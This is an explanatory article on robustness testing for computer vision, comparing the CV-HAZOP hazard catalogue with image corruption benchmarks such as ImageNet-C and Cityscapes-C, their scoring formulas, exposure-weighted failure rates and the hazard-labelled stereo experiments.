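# Hazard catalogues and image corruption benchmarks as robustness tests for computer vision

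## What hazard lists and corruption benchmarks are

Computer vision algorithms extract information from images, such as which pixels show road, where a pedestrian stands, and how far away the next car is. A robustness test measures how much accuracy an algorithm keeps when the images become difficult. Test designers have to select the difficult images because nobody can try them all. Even at 640 by 480 pixels, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) put the number of possible greyscale images at about 10 to the power of 739,811 in *CV-HAZOP*. Some researchers use methods from safety engineering to work out what could go wrong, then look for real images of it. Others degrade clean photographs with software.

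A tester might start with an ordinary daytime photograph of a street, taken through a windscreen, that shows dry asphalt, a parked van and a cyclist. To get a harder version, the tester can search for a real photograph of a similar street with low sun on a wet road, where glare hides the lane markings and half of the cyclist. Or the tester can run a program that adds synthetic fog to the original photograph, at level 3 of 5. The search is slow, and somebody has to label the new photograph by hand. Running the program takes little effort, and the old labels stay valid because the cyclist has not moved. The advantage of the search is that it finds conditions that really occurred in front of a camera.

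A visual hazard is a scene element, relation or imaging condition, such as low sun on a wet road, that is known or expected to reduce a vision algorithm's performance. A hazard catalogue is a list of visual hazards that experts have derived by a systematic procedure. A corruption is a fixed operation, such as adding synthetic fog, that a program applies to a clean image. A corruption benchmark is an existing dataset with a set of corruptions applied at several strengths, called severity levels. These levels are ordinal, so level 4 is supposed to be worse than level 3, but the size of the difference is unspecified.

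### CV-HAZOP: from guide word to hazard

The best-known hazard catalogue is based on a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a risk analysis method that originated in the chemical industry. Experts model a system, divide it into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter. A guide word is a short prompt, such as "no", "more" or "other than", that suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. In a chemical plant, applying "more" to "pressure" prompts the experts to consider a burst vessel.

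Zendel and colleagues applied this to computer vision. In their model, light carries information from a light source through a medium (air, fog, water) to objects and on to a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information along the way. They record each hazard where the loss first occurs, even though the error only becomes visible in the algorithm's output. The model has seven such places, called locations: light sources, the medium, the single object, the interplay of several objects, the optics and mechanics of the camera, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, such as transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles for the medium.

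In one entry, the location is the light source, the parameter is its intensity and the guide word is "more". The experts first interpret this combination to mean that the light source shines more strongly than expected. They then record the consequence, too much light in the scene. Zendel and colleagues do not yet count this as harmful, since a deviation can leave the algorithm's output intact or even improve it. The last column holds the hazard, an actual loss of performance, which here is overexposure of the lit objects. A tester of driving software can translate this generic entry into a low sun ahead of the car. A wet road is an example of a different entry, which applies the guide words "as well as" to an object's reflectance. The meaning is a surface that is shiny and dull at once, the consequence is a highlight on top of the ordinary reflection, and the hazard is glare that disturbs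 object recognition.

The experts had to do this for every combination of a guide word and a parameter. Seven of the guide words are standard in any HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than"). Zendel and colleagues added ten for space and time, including "where else", "close / remote" and "faster / slower". With 52 parameters across the seven locations, this gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. The finished list is longer, with 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. Some combinations have no meaning. For example, "close" and "remote" make no sense for most properties of camera electronics. At least three of the paper's authors worked through each location, and the contributors then compared and discussed their results. The work took a year. In a short article for the magazine ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger give the number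 of experts as nine.

Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome ("own car hits the front car") and works backwards to its causes, while failure modes and effects analysis starts from the known ways in which components break. Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP to these methods of risk analysis because it works for systems about which the analysts know little at the outset, and because its guide words stimulate the imagination. The grid makes it hard to forget a whole category, such as the medium or the lens, but the entries in each cell are still limited to what a handful of specialists could think of. The list also gives no frequency or magnitude for its entries, so it does not distinguish a hazard that a car meets every sunny evening from one that it may never meet.

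To use the list, a tester specifies the task and its operating conditions, strikes out the entries that do not apply, and searches a dataset for images of the rest. The dataset's coverage is the share of relevant hazards it contains, and each missing hazard roughly describes a photograph that somebody still has to take. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger hope that testers could select the right 100 km instead of driving a million. WildDash, a driving dataset whose images carry labels for visual hazards, later put the idea into practice.

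### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard corruption benchmark, ImageNet-C. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories. This makes 75 degraded versions of every image. The corruptions fall into four families. The table shows the error rates, averaged over the five levels, of AlexNet, an early neural network used as the baseline for scoring.

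| Family | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error in per cent |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6, shot 89.4, impulse 92.3 |
| Blur | defocus 82.0, frosted glass 82.6, motion 78.6, zoom 79.8 |
| Weather | snow 86.7, frost 82.7, fog 81.9, brightness 56.5 |
| Digital | contrast 85.3, elastic distortion 64.6, pixelation 71.8, JPEG compression 60.7 |

Most of these corruptions have physical causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a moving camera. Some corruptions are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the test is supposed to measure how a network handles types of degradation that were not in its training data. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

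Hendrycks and Dietterich describe no procedure for choosing the strengths of the corruptions. They reason that corruptions occur at varying intensities in the world, show a frog under five levels of impulse noise, and remark that the levels run from "negligible to pulverizing". The values are in the code, and the Python package yamle contains an adapted copy. For images of the usual size, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and JPEG quality is 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7. The values have no physical units and no comment explaining their origin.

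Two numbers, 2.5 and 1.7, define fog at level 3. The program generates a random cloud texture, multiplies it by 2.5, adds it to the photograph and rescales the sum to the original brightness range. The 1.7 controls how rough the cloud looks at fine scales. In a photograph that contains a pure white pixel, the rescaling leaves the scene with 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 29 per cent, of its contrast. The scene keeps 40 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 5. Level 4 uses 2.5 again and changes only the roughness, so the scene loses no further contrast between levels 3 and 4. The calculation does not use an object's distance from the camera, so near and far objects get the same treatment.

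Tests of this design are still in use. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied seven corruptions at five levels to 2,000 road scenes and recorded how often a model changed its verdict on whether a scene was hazardous. He chose a plausible range for each corruption and divided it evenly. His JPEG quality settings are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, so his level 4 for JPEG is milder than level 1 in ImageNet-C. A reader therefore needs to know the benchmark to interpret a term like "level 3", and even within ImageNet-C the code uses different constants for small images.

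Other recent papers note limits of the severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal image representations, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial search and rescue, has three levels, from mild to severe, and disclaims any match with specific real events. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the levels of ImageNet-C are unevenly spaced in measured distortion.

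### The corruption error, with an example

A plain average of error rates over all 75 versions would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The corruption error of the model is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

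and the mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by construction, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error at every level. It captures the decline alone, so that a network gets no credit for having been good to begin with.

Suppose a benchmark had only two corruptions, and the error rates, in per cent, were these invented ones:

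| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new model | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 225 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 40 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 375 |
| JPEG, new model | 20 | 30 | 32 | 36 | 42 | 60 | 200 |
| JPEG, AlexNet | 40 | 42 | 44 | 48 | 54 | 62 | 250 |

The corruption error is 225/375 = 60 per cent for fog and 200/250 = 80 per cent for JPEG, so the mCE is 70 per cent. The new model makes fewer mistakes on JPEG images than on foggy ones (40 per cent against 45 on average), but its corruption error is higher for JPEG because AlexNet did comparatively well there. The relative measure is (225 − 100)/(375 − 200), about 71 per cent, for fog and (200 − 100)/(250 − 200), or 200 per cent, for JPEG, with a mean of about 136 per cent. The new model is therefore clearly better than AlexNet by the first measure and worse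 by the second. The worse result comes entirely from JPEG, where the new model loses twice as much accuracy as AlexNet. On fog it loses less, and over both corruptions together the two networks lose the same amount, 225 percentage points summed over the levels.

Real networks show a weaker form of this pattern. ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor to AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7 per cent and a relative mCE of 105.0 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came almost entirely from higher general accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. A reader who sees only one of the two numbers could miss either the gain in accuracy or the lack of progress in robustness.

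Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights, which were not chosen to reflect practical importance. One extra percentage point of average error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness (1/0.565) but only 1.1 points for impulse noise (1/0.923). Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions whose probabilities approximate their real-world frequency, but the score they compute doesn't include frequencies. It averages the corruption errors with equal weight and treats severity levels 1 and 5 alike, regardless of exposure, the share of operating time during which a condition is present.

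### Cityscapes-C

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driving in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size, kept the five levels, and created Cityscapes-C by corrupting the validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They did the same with two general-purpose datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The task is object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. Accuracy on Cityscapes is measured by average precision (AP), which rewards correct detections at several degrees of overlap between the predicted box and the true one.

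Their score is simpler than the mCE, with no reference network. If $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's AP under corruption $c$ at level $s$, the mean performance under corruption is

$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

and the relative performance under corruption, rPC, is mPC divided by the performance on clean images. The benchmark ranks models by mPC. The rPC tells how much of its clean performance a detector keeps. The invented model above, with accuracy in place of AP, would have an mPC of 57.5 per cent (the mean of 55 and 60) and, with a clean accuracy of 80 per cent, an rPC of about 72 per cent.

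The detector Faster R-CNN reached an average precision (AP) of 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones. Its relative performance under corruption (rPC), the share of its clean performance that it kept, was 33.4 per cent. On PASCAL VOC it was about 60 per cent. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the rPC is lower on Cityscapes because street scenes contain many small objects. If so, rPC depends on the dataset as well as the detector, and a figure from one dataset does not apply to another.

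### Three things "predicts field failures" can mean

People who build or buy vision systems want these tests to predict field failures, meaning perception errors that a deployed or road-tested system makes under real operating conditions. Saying that a test "predicts field failures" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A test may rank models correctly, meaning that if detector A scores above detector B on the test, A also makes fewer errors on the road. A buyer choosing between two detectors needs only this ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich promise something similar when they present ImageNet-C as a way to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. The scores can differ greatly from error rates in traffic, as long as the order is right.

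A test may estimate how much accuracy is lost, so that a 20-point drop on foggy test images means a drop of about 20 points in real fog. This is much harder to achieve, because the fog in the test has to match some real fog in strength. Estimating the number of errors in a year of driving also requires the exposure, which is the number of hours the car will drive in fog.

Hazard catalogues aim to identify the conditions that cause a vision system to fail. Engineers might learn, for example, that low sun causes failures and drizzle does not. A catalogue can achieve this without producing any accuracy figures. Zendel and colleagues distinguish benchmarking, which ranks algorithms on a fixed dataset, from validation, which uses difficult cases to find shortcomings, and they consider benchmark datasets unsuitable for validation.

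Michaelis and colleagues offer their benchmark as a useful approximation for predicting performance under natural distortions such as rain, snow and fog. In their own experiments, it correctly predicted which of three training methods would do best on snowy images but not the order of the other two, so these two kinds of prediction need to be assessed separately. They trained Faster R-CNN on normal images, on images repainted in the style of random paintings, and on both together. On Cityscapes-C, mixed training scored an mPC of 17.2, repainted images 14.7 and normal images 12.2. They then repeated the three kinds of training with clear-weather images from BDD100K, a set of real driving videos, and tested the detector on snowy ones. Mixed training scored an AP of 24.2, normal images 23.6 and repainted images 18.7.

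Cityscapes-C was much less accurate as an estimate of the loss. The normally trained detector kept 33.4 per cent of its performance on Cityscapes-C and 84.9 per cent in real snow. The comparison is loose, because it crosses two datasets and compares an average over 15 corruptions with a single kind of weather, which is often mild in BDD100K. The average provides no evidence on the third claim, since an mPC of 12.2 does not identify any condition. Scores for single corruptions can, but only for conditions that somebody has programmed, and none of the 15 reproduces low sun on a wet road.

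## What each list contains and what a score on it can imply

A test score can reflect only failures that the test's images provoke, so the contents of the two lists limit what a score can imply. Hendrycks and Dietterich name a physical cause for 14 of their 15 corruptions, and each cause belongs to one of the seven locations in the CV-HAZOP model. The table puts every corruption at the location of its cause and adds hazards from the catalogue that none of the 15 corruptions imitates. Some of these hazards appear in the original paper by Zendel and colleagues, and the others appear in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that collects four papers on the catalogue and its uses.

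| Location | Corruptions | Hazards that no corruption imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | brightness, contrast | a focused beam that leaves much of an object in the dark |
| Medium | fog, snow | particles that fill only one half of the scene |
| Single object | none | an object without texture, local glare on a shiny surface |
| Relations between objects | frosted glass blur | a mirrored scene taken for real, one object hiding another |
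| Optics and mechanics | defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, frost | a ghost image of the aperture that looks like an object |
| Electronics | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | swapped colour channels |
| Algorithm | none | an incomplete model of the objects to be found |
| No clear location | elastic distortion | |

Nine of the 15 corruptions imitate effects that arise in the camera. The placement of three corruptions is debatable. Frosted glass is an object if it is in a window, but part of the optics if it is in the camera housing. Contrast depends on both the lighting and the colour of the photographed object. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards something, while the closest catalogue entry describes the same radial blur around an object that expands or shrinks. Even if all three were classed as object effects, there would be three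 object effects and eight camera effects.

Other robustness studies share ImageNet-C's emphasis on the camera. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reviewed 53 studies of robustness to natural image degradation in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They sorted the degradations by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor or in later processing, a division by cause that the 2026 *Causally Grounded Taxonomy* also attempts. Twenty-five studies concentrated on sensor effects such as noise, nine on environmental effects such as lighting and rain, and seven on processing effects such as compression. Another 13 tested a mixture. Sensor effects are probably popular because they are easy to program, since noise acts on pixels in the same way whatever the pixels show.

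Elastic distortion stretches or contracts small regions of the image, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give no cause for it. The closest candidate in the catalogue is the texture of the medium, a parameter that covers density fluctuations and surfaces such as water waves. Hot air above a road bends light in a similarly patchy way. But nobody has tied the strength of the distortion to a temperature or a distance, so an engineer cannot tell from a poor score which roads or weather to avoid. Pixelation and JPEG compression come from the camera's resolution and compression, which the manufacturer chooses and a buyer can look up, not from driving conditions.

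A corruption can share a location with a hazard and still imitate it poorly. The catalogue entry for an optically thick medium describes fog or haze that reduces visibility depending on the distance from the camera. The fog in ImageNet-C lacks this defining property because it affects near and far objects alike.

### Hazards without a corruption

Many hazards in the nearly empty rows are ordinary sights. Zendel and colleagues tested their catalogue on stereo vision, which calculates distances by finding the same point in the images from two cameras. A blank wall has no texture, so the algorithm can't match any point on it reliably. A row of identical posts has too many similar points, and the algorithm mistakes one post for the next. A large shop window close to the camera reflects the street, and the algorithm treats the reflection as a real scene. A parked van hides half of a cyclist. Glare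 also belongs here because it covers a single patch of the image, which may contain the lane marking, whereas the brightness corruption lightens the whole image.

A program that receives only a finished photograph cannot easily produce such scenes, because it has no information about which pixels belong to the cyclist or what a mirror beside the road would reflect. It also has to keep the labels valid, and adding a van in front of the cyclist changes the correct answer. No image operation can create the faults listed under the algorithm location, because they are in the software under test.

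The gaps would do little harm if robustness to noise and blur carried over to hidden objects. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this kind of transfer in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. In their terms, two corruptions overlap if robustness to one goes together with robustness to the other. To measure the overlap, they train three copies of a network: a standard copy on clean images, a copy $m_1$ with corruption $c_1$ applied to half of its training images, and a copy $m_2$ with corruption $c_2$. Write $R_c^m$ for the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$, divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score is

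$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares how much training on $c_1$ helps against $c_2$ with how much training on $c_2$ itself helps. If training on blur helps against noise half as much as training on noise does, and the same holds with blur and noise swapped, the score is 0.5.

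Laugros and his co-authors then looked for corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" paints a single-shade strip along the edge of the image. "Obstruction" places a single-shade square somewhere in the image, covering 5 to 29 per cent of it. The researchers tested a standard ResNet-50 and networks from four training methods that improve robustness on ImageNet-C. The table gives the corruption errors (lower is better).

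| Network | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 corruptions) | Other 7 corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment has the lowest error in both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions but the highest error on the two new corruptions, border and obstruction. Of the four special training methods, only AugMix does no worse than the standard network on these two. A buyer who expects partly hidden objects and chooses by the ImageNet-C score would therefore pick the worst of these five networks. The evidence is limited because it covers only five networks and a plain square is a crude stand-in for a van. It does show that a network can do better than another on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and worse on a corruption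 outside that set.

The same table also shows that equal weights give an advantage to training methods that help against the first group, whose eight corruptions overlap heavily. A method that helps against one of them tends to help against the others, so the score counts much the same improvement several times. All four methods gained more in this group (10 to 22 points) than in the other (5 to 10 points). Laugros and colleagues recommend adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already included.

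### What the catalogue leaves out

The catalogue covers far more kinds of difficulty than the 15 corruptions, but it gives no magnitudes or frequencies. Zendel and his co-authors thought tests should ideally increase each hazard step by step until the algorithm fails, much as severity levels increase each corruption, but they left this to future work. Failure modes and effects analysis, unlike HAZOP, also includes estimating how probable each failure is.

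Coverage counts every entry once, so summarising a dataset by its coverage raises the same difficulty as using the mean corruption error. A dataset that contains 70 per cent of the relevant hazards may lack a common one, such as low sun, and include a rare one, such as two mirrors facing each other. The entries also overlap. For stereo vision, six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. Zendel and a partly different group later reviewed the catalogue again for the same task, merged duplicates, dropped extreme cases and were left with 117.

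The catalogue has no test images, and finding them is hard. The same group searched established stereo datasets, including the driving dataset KITTI, for the 117 hazards. They found 48, and another 50 were missing from every dataset. They set others aside because reference measurements were missing, the affected area was too small or the analysts disagreed. The hazards without an image included a camera slightly out of focus, strong noise in a well-lit scene, and radial motion blur. ImageNet-C contains corruptions similar to all three, which a program can apply to any photograph in a fraction of a second. So corruptions can provide test images for some of the hazards missing from datasets of real photographs, particularly those that arise in the camera.

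The results also depend on the people involved. The experts named in the original paper came from research institutes, a university and Siemens, and none from a carmaker. Later users had to interpret generic entries for their own task, and Zendel reports that analysts' readings of the same entry differed considerably. His group responded by writing one agreed description per entry and having at least two people examine each dataset, which makes the results more consistent. Zendel and colleagues do not consider the list final and want to extend it with experience from systems in operation. According to the dissertation, the full checklist has 1,470 entries. The list may not have grown by half since the first count of 947, because the identification numbers already ran past 1,300 in 2017, when the count was still 947.

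### From a test score to a failure rate

The number that matters to an operator is how often the system fails in use. Divide the operating time into conditions $c$ and strengths $s$, including clear weather, so that every moment belongs to exactly one combination. Write $e_{c,s}$ for the exposure, the share of time that the system spends in a combination, and $p_{c,s}$ for the probability that it fails there. The field failure rate is

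$$F = \sum_{c}\sum_{s} e_{c,s}\,p_{c,s}$$

A benchmark with 15 corruptions and five levels reports an equal-weight mean instead:

$$M = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} p_{c,s}$$

Each of the 75 combinations has a weight of 1/75, or about 1.3 per cent, and clear weather has a weight of zero. The mean corruption error also divides by AlexNet's errors, which changes the weights again. A catalogue helps to identify the conditions to include in the first sum. A corruption benchmark estimates some of the failure probabilities, provided that the synthetic condition resembles the real one, but neither it nor the catalogue contains the exposures.

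Two invented detectors are tested on a benchmark with only noise, blur and fog. Detector A misses 10 per cent of objects in noise, 10 per cent in blur and 40 per cent in fog, a mean of 20 per cent. Detector B misses 30, 30 and 15 per cent, a mean of 25 per cent, so the benchmark ranks A first. In this example, the cars using the detectors encounter noise 1 per cent of the time, blur 1 per cent and fog 8 per cent, and the synthetic conditions perfectly copy the real ones.

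| Condition | Exposure (per cent) | A misses (per cent) | B misses (per cent) | Added to A's overall miss rate (points) | Added to B's overall miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Blur | 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fog | 8 | 40 | 15 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Noise, blur and fog together | 10 | | | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Glare, absent from the benchmark | 5 | 20 | 60 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
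| All four together | 15 | | | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The three benchmark conditions add 3.4 percentage points to A's overall miss rate and 1.8 to B's. If the two detectors do equally well in clear weather, B is the better choice, although the benchmark ranks A higher. Including glare puts A ahead again. With an exposure of 5 per cent and miss rates of 20 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, glare adds 1 point for A and 3 for B, bringing the total increases to 4.4 and 4.8 points. The benchmark's ranking is then correct only by chance, since its score contains no information about glare.

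The choice of corruptions in the benchmark matters as much as the exposures. If noise and blur overlapped completely, designers following the advice of Laugros and colleagues would keep only one of them. The means would then be 25 per cent for A and 22.5 per cent for B, and the ranking would change even though the detectors were the same. Removing overlap prevents double counting, but it does not bring the weights closer to the time that cars spend in each condition.

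These reversals are possible only because each detector misses fewer objects than the other in some conditions. A buyer can check whether one detector is better in every benchmark condition by comparing scores on individual corruptions rather than mean scores. A condition the benchmark omits, such as glare, could still reverse the order.

The levels of strength also need to be weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that A's 40 per cent miss rate in fog is the mean of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent at levels 1 to 5. If four fifths of the foggy hours resemble level 1 and the rest resemble level 2, A misses only 22 per cent in fog, and fog adds about 1.8 points to its overall miss rate instead of 3.2. This calculation requires knowing which real fog resembles each level.

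Conditions also occur together. Images taken in fog at night contain sensor noise, and a detector that copes with fog and noise separately may fail when they combine. The formula for the field failure rate therefore needs a separate term for foggy nights. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from light JPEG compression of all its images. Its 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and testing every pair with five severity levels for each corruption would require 2,625 combinations instead of 75.

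### Weighting corruptions by likelihood

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), a group from the company neurocat and from Volkswagen, proposed a test with such weights in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*. They argue that a very damaging image change that practically never occurs calls for less action than a milder one that occurs regularly. Following decision theory, they define risk as the expected loss over all images and all changes to them. A tester splits the intended use into components, such as city streets in rain, estimates the average loss $\hat\rho_i$ in each, and combines them with weights $\alpha_i$:

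$$\hat\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the weights equal the exposures, this is the field failure rate from above. The loss can also express how bad an error is. In an example from Schwerdtner and colleagues, overlooking a pedestrian matters more if the system has marked the ground there as drivable. They store the result for every image, so a tester can change the weights later without running the network again.

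Their own experiment did not use likelihoods. They compared 20 versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, under changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotations, noise, artificial rain and fog, and three kinds of deliberate attack. They mention that a tester could weight these by probability of occurrence, but they calculated the final risk value as a plain mean of all their indicators. The result therefore depends on which changes they included, as it does in ImageNet-C. In their conclusion, they leave it to others to create realistic data distributions and loss functions for particular applications.

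*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) gives a legal argument for such estimates. The European Machinery Directive requires a risk assessment for machinery, with risk defined as a combination of the probability and severity of a hazardous event. The paper uses corruption robustness to estimate the probability, assuming that corruptions follow some statistical distribution. The estimate holds only for the distribution the tester assumed. If that distribution contains too little fog, the estimated probability of failure will be too low for a detector like A.

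All these proposals are hard to apply in practice because testers seldom know the exposures. Drenkow and colleagues found that the true likelihood of synthetic corruptions was "often unknown or not examined" in the studies they reviewed. They suggest estimating it from records such as time of day, location and sensor calibration, or from measurements of image quality. Even good estimates would apply only to one place and one use. Snow is rare in Egypt and Florida, to take their example, and a delivery van that works at night is exposed to more sensor noise than a school bus.

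One argument for equal weights in a public benchmark is that no single set of exposures would suit every user. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure general robustness, and equal weights are at least easy to understand and the same for every laboratory. Invented exposures could make a score look more precise than it is. If a benchmark's publishers release the error for every corruption and level, users can also apply their own weights.

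Users often need only a rough idea of the exposures to do this. In the example without glare, with noise and blur at 1 per cent each, the two detectors perform equally well when fog is present 1.6 per cent of the time. An operator who is sure that the cars spend more time than that in fog can choose B without knowing whether the true figure is 4 or 12 per cent. The same calculation for glare, with fog at 8 per cent, gives a threshold of 4 per cent, but this threshold depends on the invented miss rates of 20 and 60 per cent. For real detectors, somebody would first have to measure these rates on images with glare.

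## Tests on real images labelled with visual hazards

The researchers who compiled the CV-HAZOP hazard list also measured how much accuracy vision algorithms lose on images that contain those hazards. They first tested stereo algorithms on existing datasets. Later they built two driving datasets, WildDash and WildDash 2, in which every image has hazard labels.

### The stereo experiment

Zendel and colleagues had their six experts search three datasets for the 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision. The datasets were the 2006 and 2014 editions of Middlebury, which show indoor scenes, and the driving dataset KITTI. The experts had set aside another 106 entries that they could not judge from the test images alone. Outlining every occurrence would have taken too long, so they outlined at least one example of each hazard in each dataset that contained it. They drew 55 outlines in Middlebury 2006,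 80 in Middlebury 2014 and 101 in KITTI.

The researchers then ran six stereo algorithms, which estimate the disparity at each pixel, or how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Near points shift more than distant ones. A pixel counted as wrong if its estimated disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm returned no value.

A high error rate inside the outlines would by itself be weak evidence that the hazards cause the errors, because small patches, or the images that contain hazards, might be harder in general. So Zendel and colleagues calculated the error rate over four areas, which they call masks: the outlined shape, a box of equal size around the same centre, a box of that size at a random place in the same image, and the whole image except for a strip at the left edge. If the hazards cause the errors, the shape and its box should have high error rates,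 and the random box should have a rate similar to the whole image's, which is what they found. The table gives the error rate inside the outlined shapes divided by the error rate over whole images.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z value (2017 analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD block matching | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Census block matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 5.95 |
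| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 | 4.89 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 | 2.19 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 4.03 |
| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 | 0.87 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and the median is 1.63, so a typical algorithm made about 60 per cent more errors in the outlined areas than elsewhere in the dataset.

The z values come from a longer version of the study, published in 2017, which Zendel includes in his dissertation. This version uses 100 random boxes per outline instead of one, and its ratios differ from those above by at most 0.14. It also adds a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each image pair, the researchers subtract the error rate under one mask from that under another. They rank the differences by size, ignoring the signs, then restore the signs and add up the ranks. If the two masks are equally difficult, positive and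 negative ranks roughly cancel. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives z, and chance produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction less than 5 per cent of the time. For example, if ten image pairs all differ in the same direction, the sum is 55, its standard deviation is about 19.6, and z is 2.8.

Pooled over all algorithms and datasets, the outlined shapes were significantly harder than the whole images (z = 9.64), but the random boxes were not significantly different from them (|z| = 1.10), so the difficulty was in the places the experts had marked. Cross-scale aggregation was the only one of the six algorithms for which the outlined shapes were not significantly harder. Its ratios were all above 1, but the difference was too irregular to be significant.

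The KITTI results are the weakest part of the experiment. A laser scanner supplied the reference distances, and many of the things that cause errors in stereo vision, such as reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials, also cause errors in laser scans. Reference values exist for 45.7 per cent of the pixels in KITTI and for only 37.4 per cent of those inside the outlines, compared with over 90 per cent in both Middlebury datasets. The researchers could score only pixels with a reference value, and the missing pixels are probably among the hardest, so a ratio such as 1.05 may understate the effect. The KITTI ratios also vary more than the others, and Zendel and colleagues call them erratic.

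The two block matchers and semi-global matching use a texture threshold, which discards results where the image has too little texture. The researchers counted every missing value as an error, although for a car a missing distance is usually less dangerous than a wrong one. These algorithms would therefore do badly on a blank wall even if they correctly discarded their results for it. Lack of texture is one of the most frequent hazards in the three datasets, so this scoring may partly explain why these algorithms have the three largest z values.

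The experiment also lacks a comparison with experts who did not have the catalogue. Specialists in stereo vision know that blank walls and reflections cause trouble, and they might have outlined much the same areas without it. The result shows that people using the catalogue can find difficult areas, but not how much the catalogue helped. The experiment does not cover the whole catalogue either, because all three datasets lack many of the effects caused by the medium, by the sensor and by several light sources acting together.

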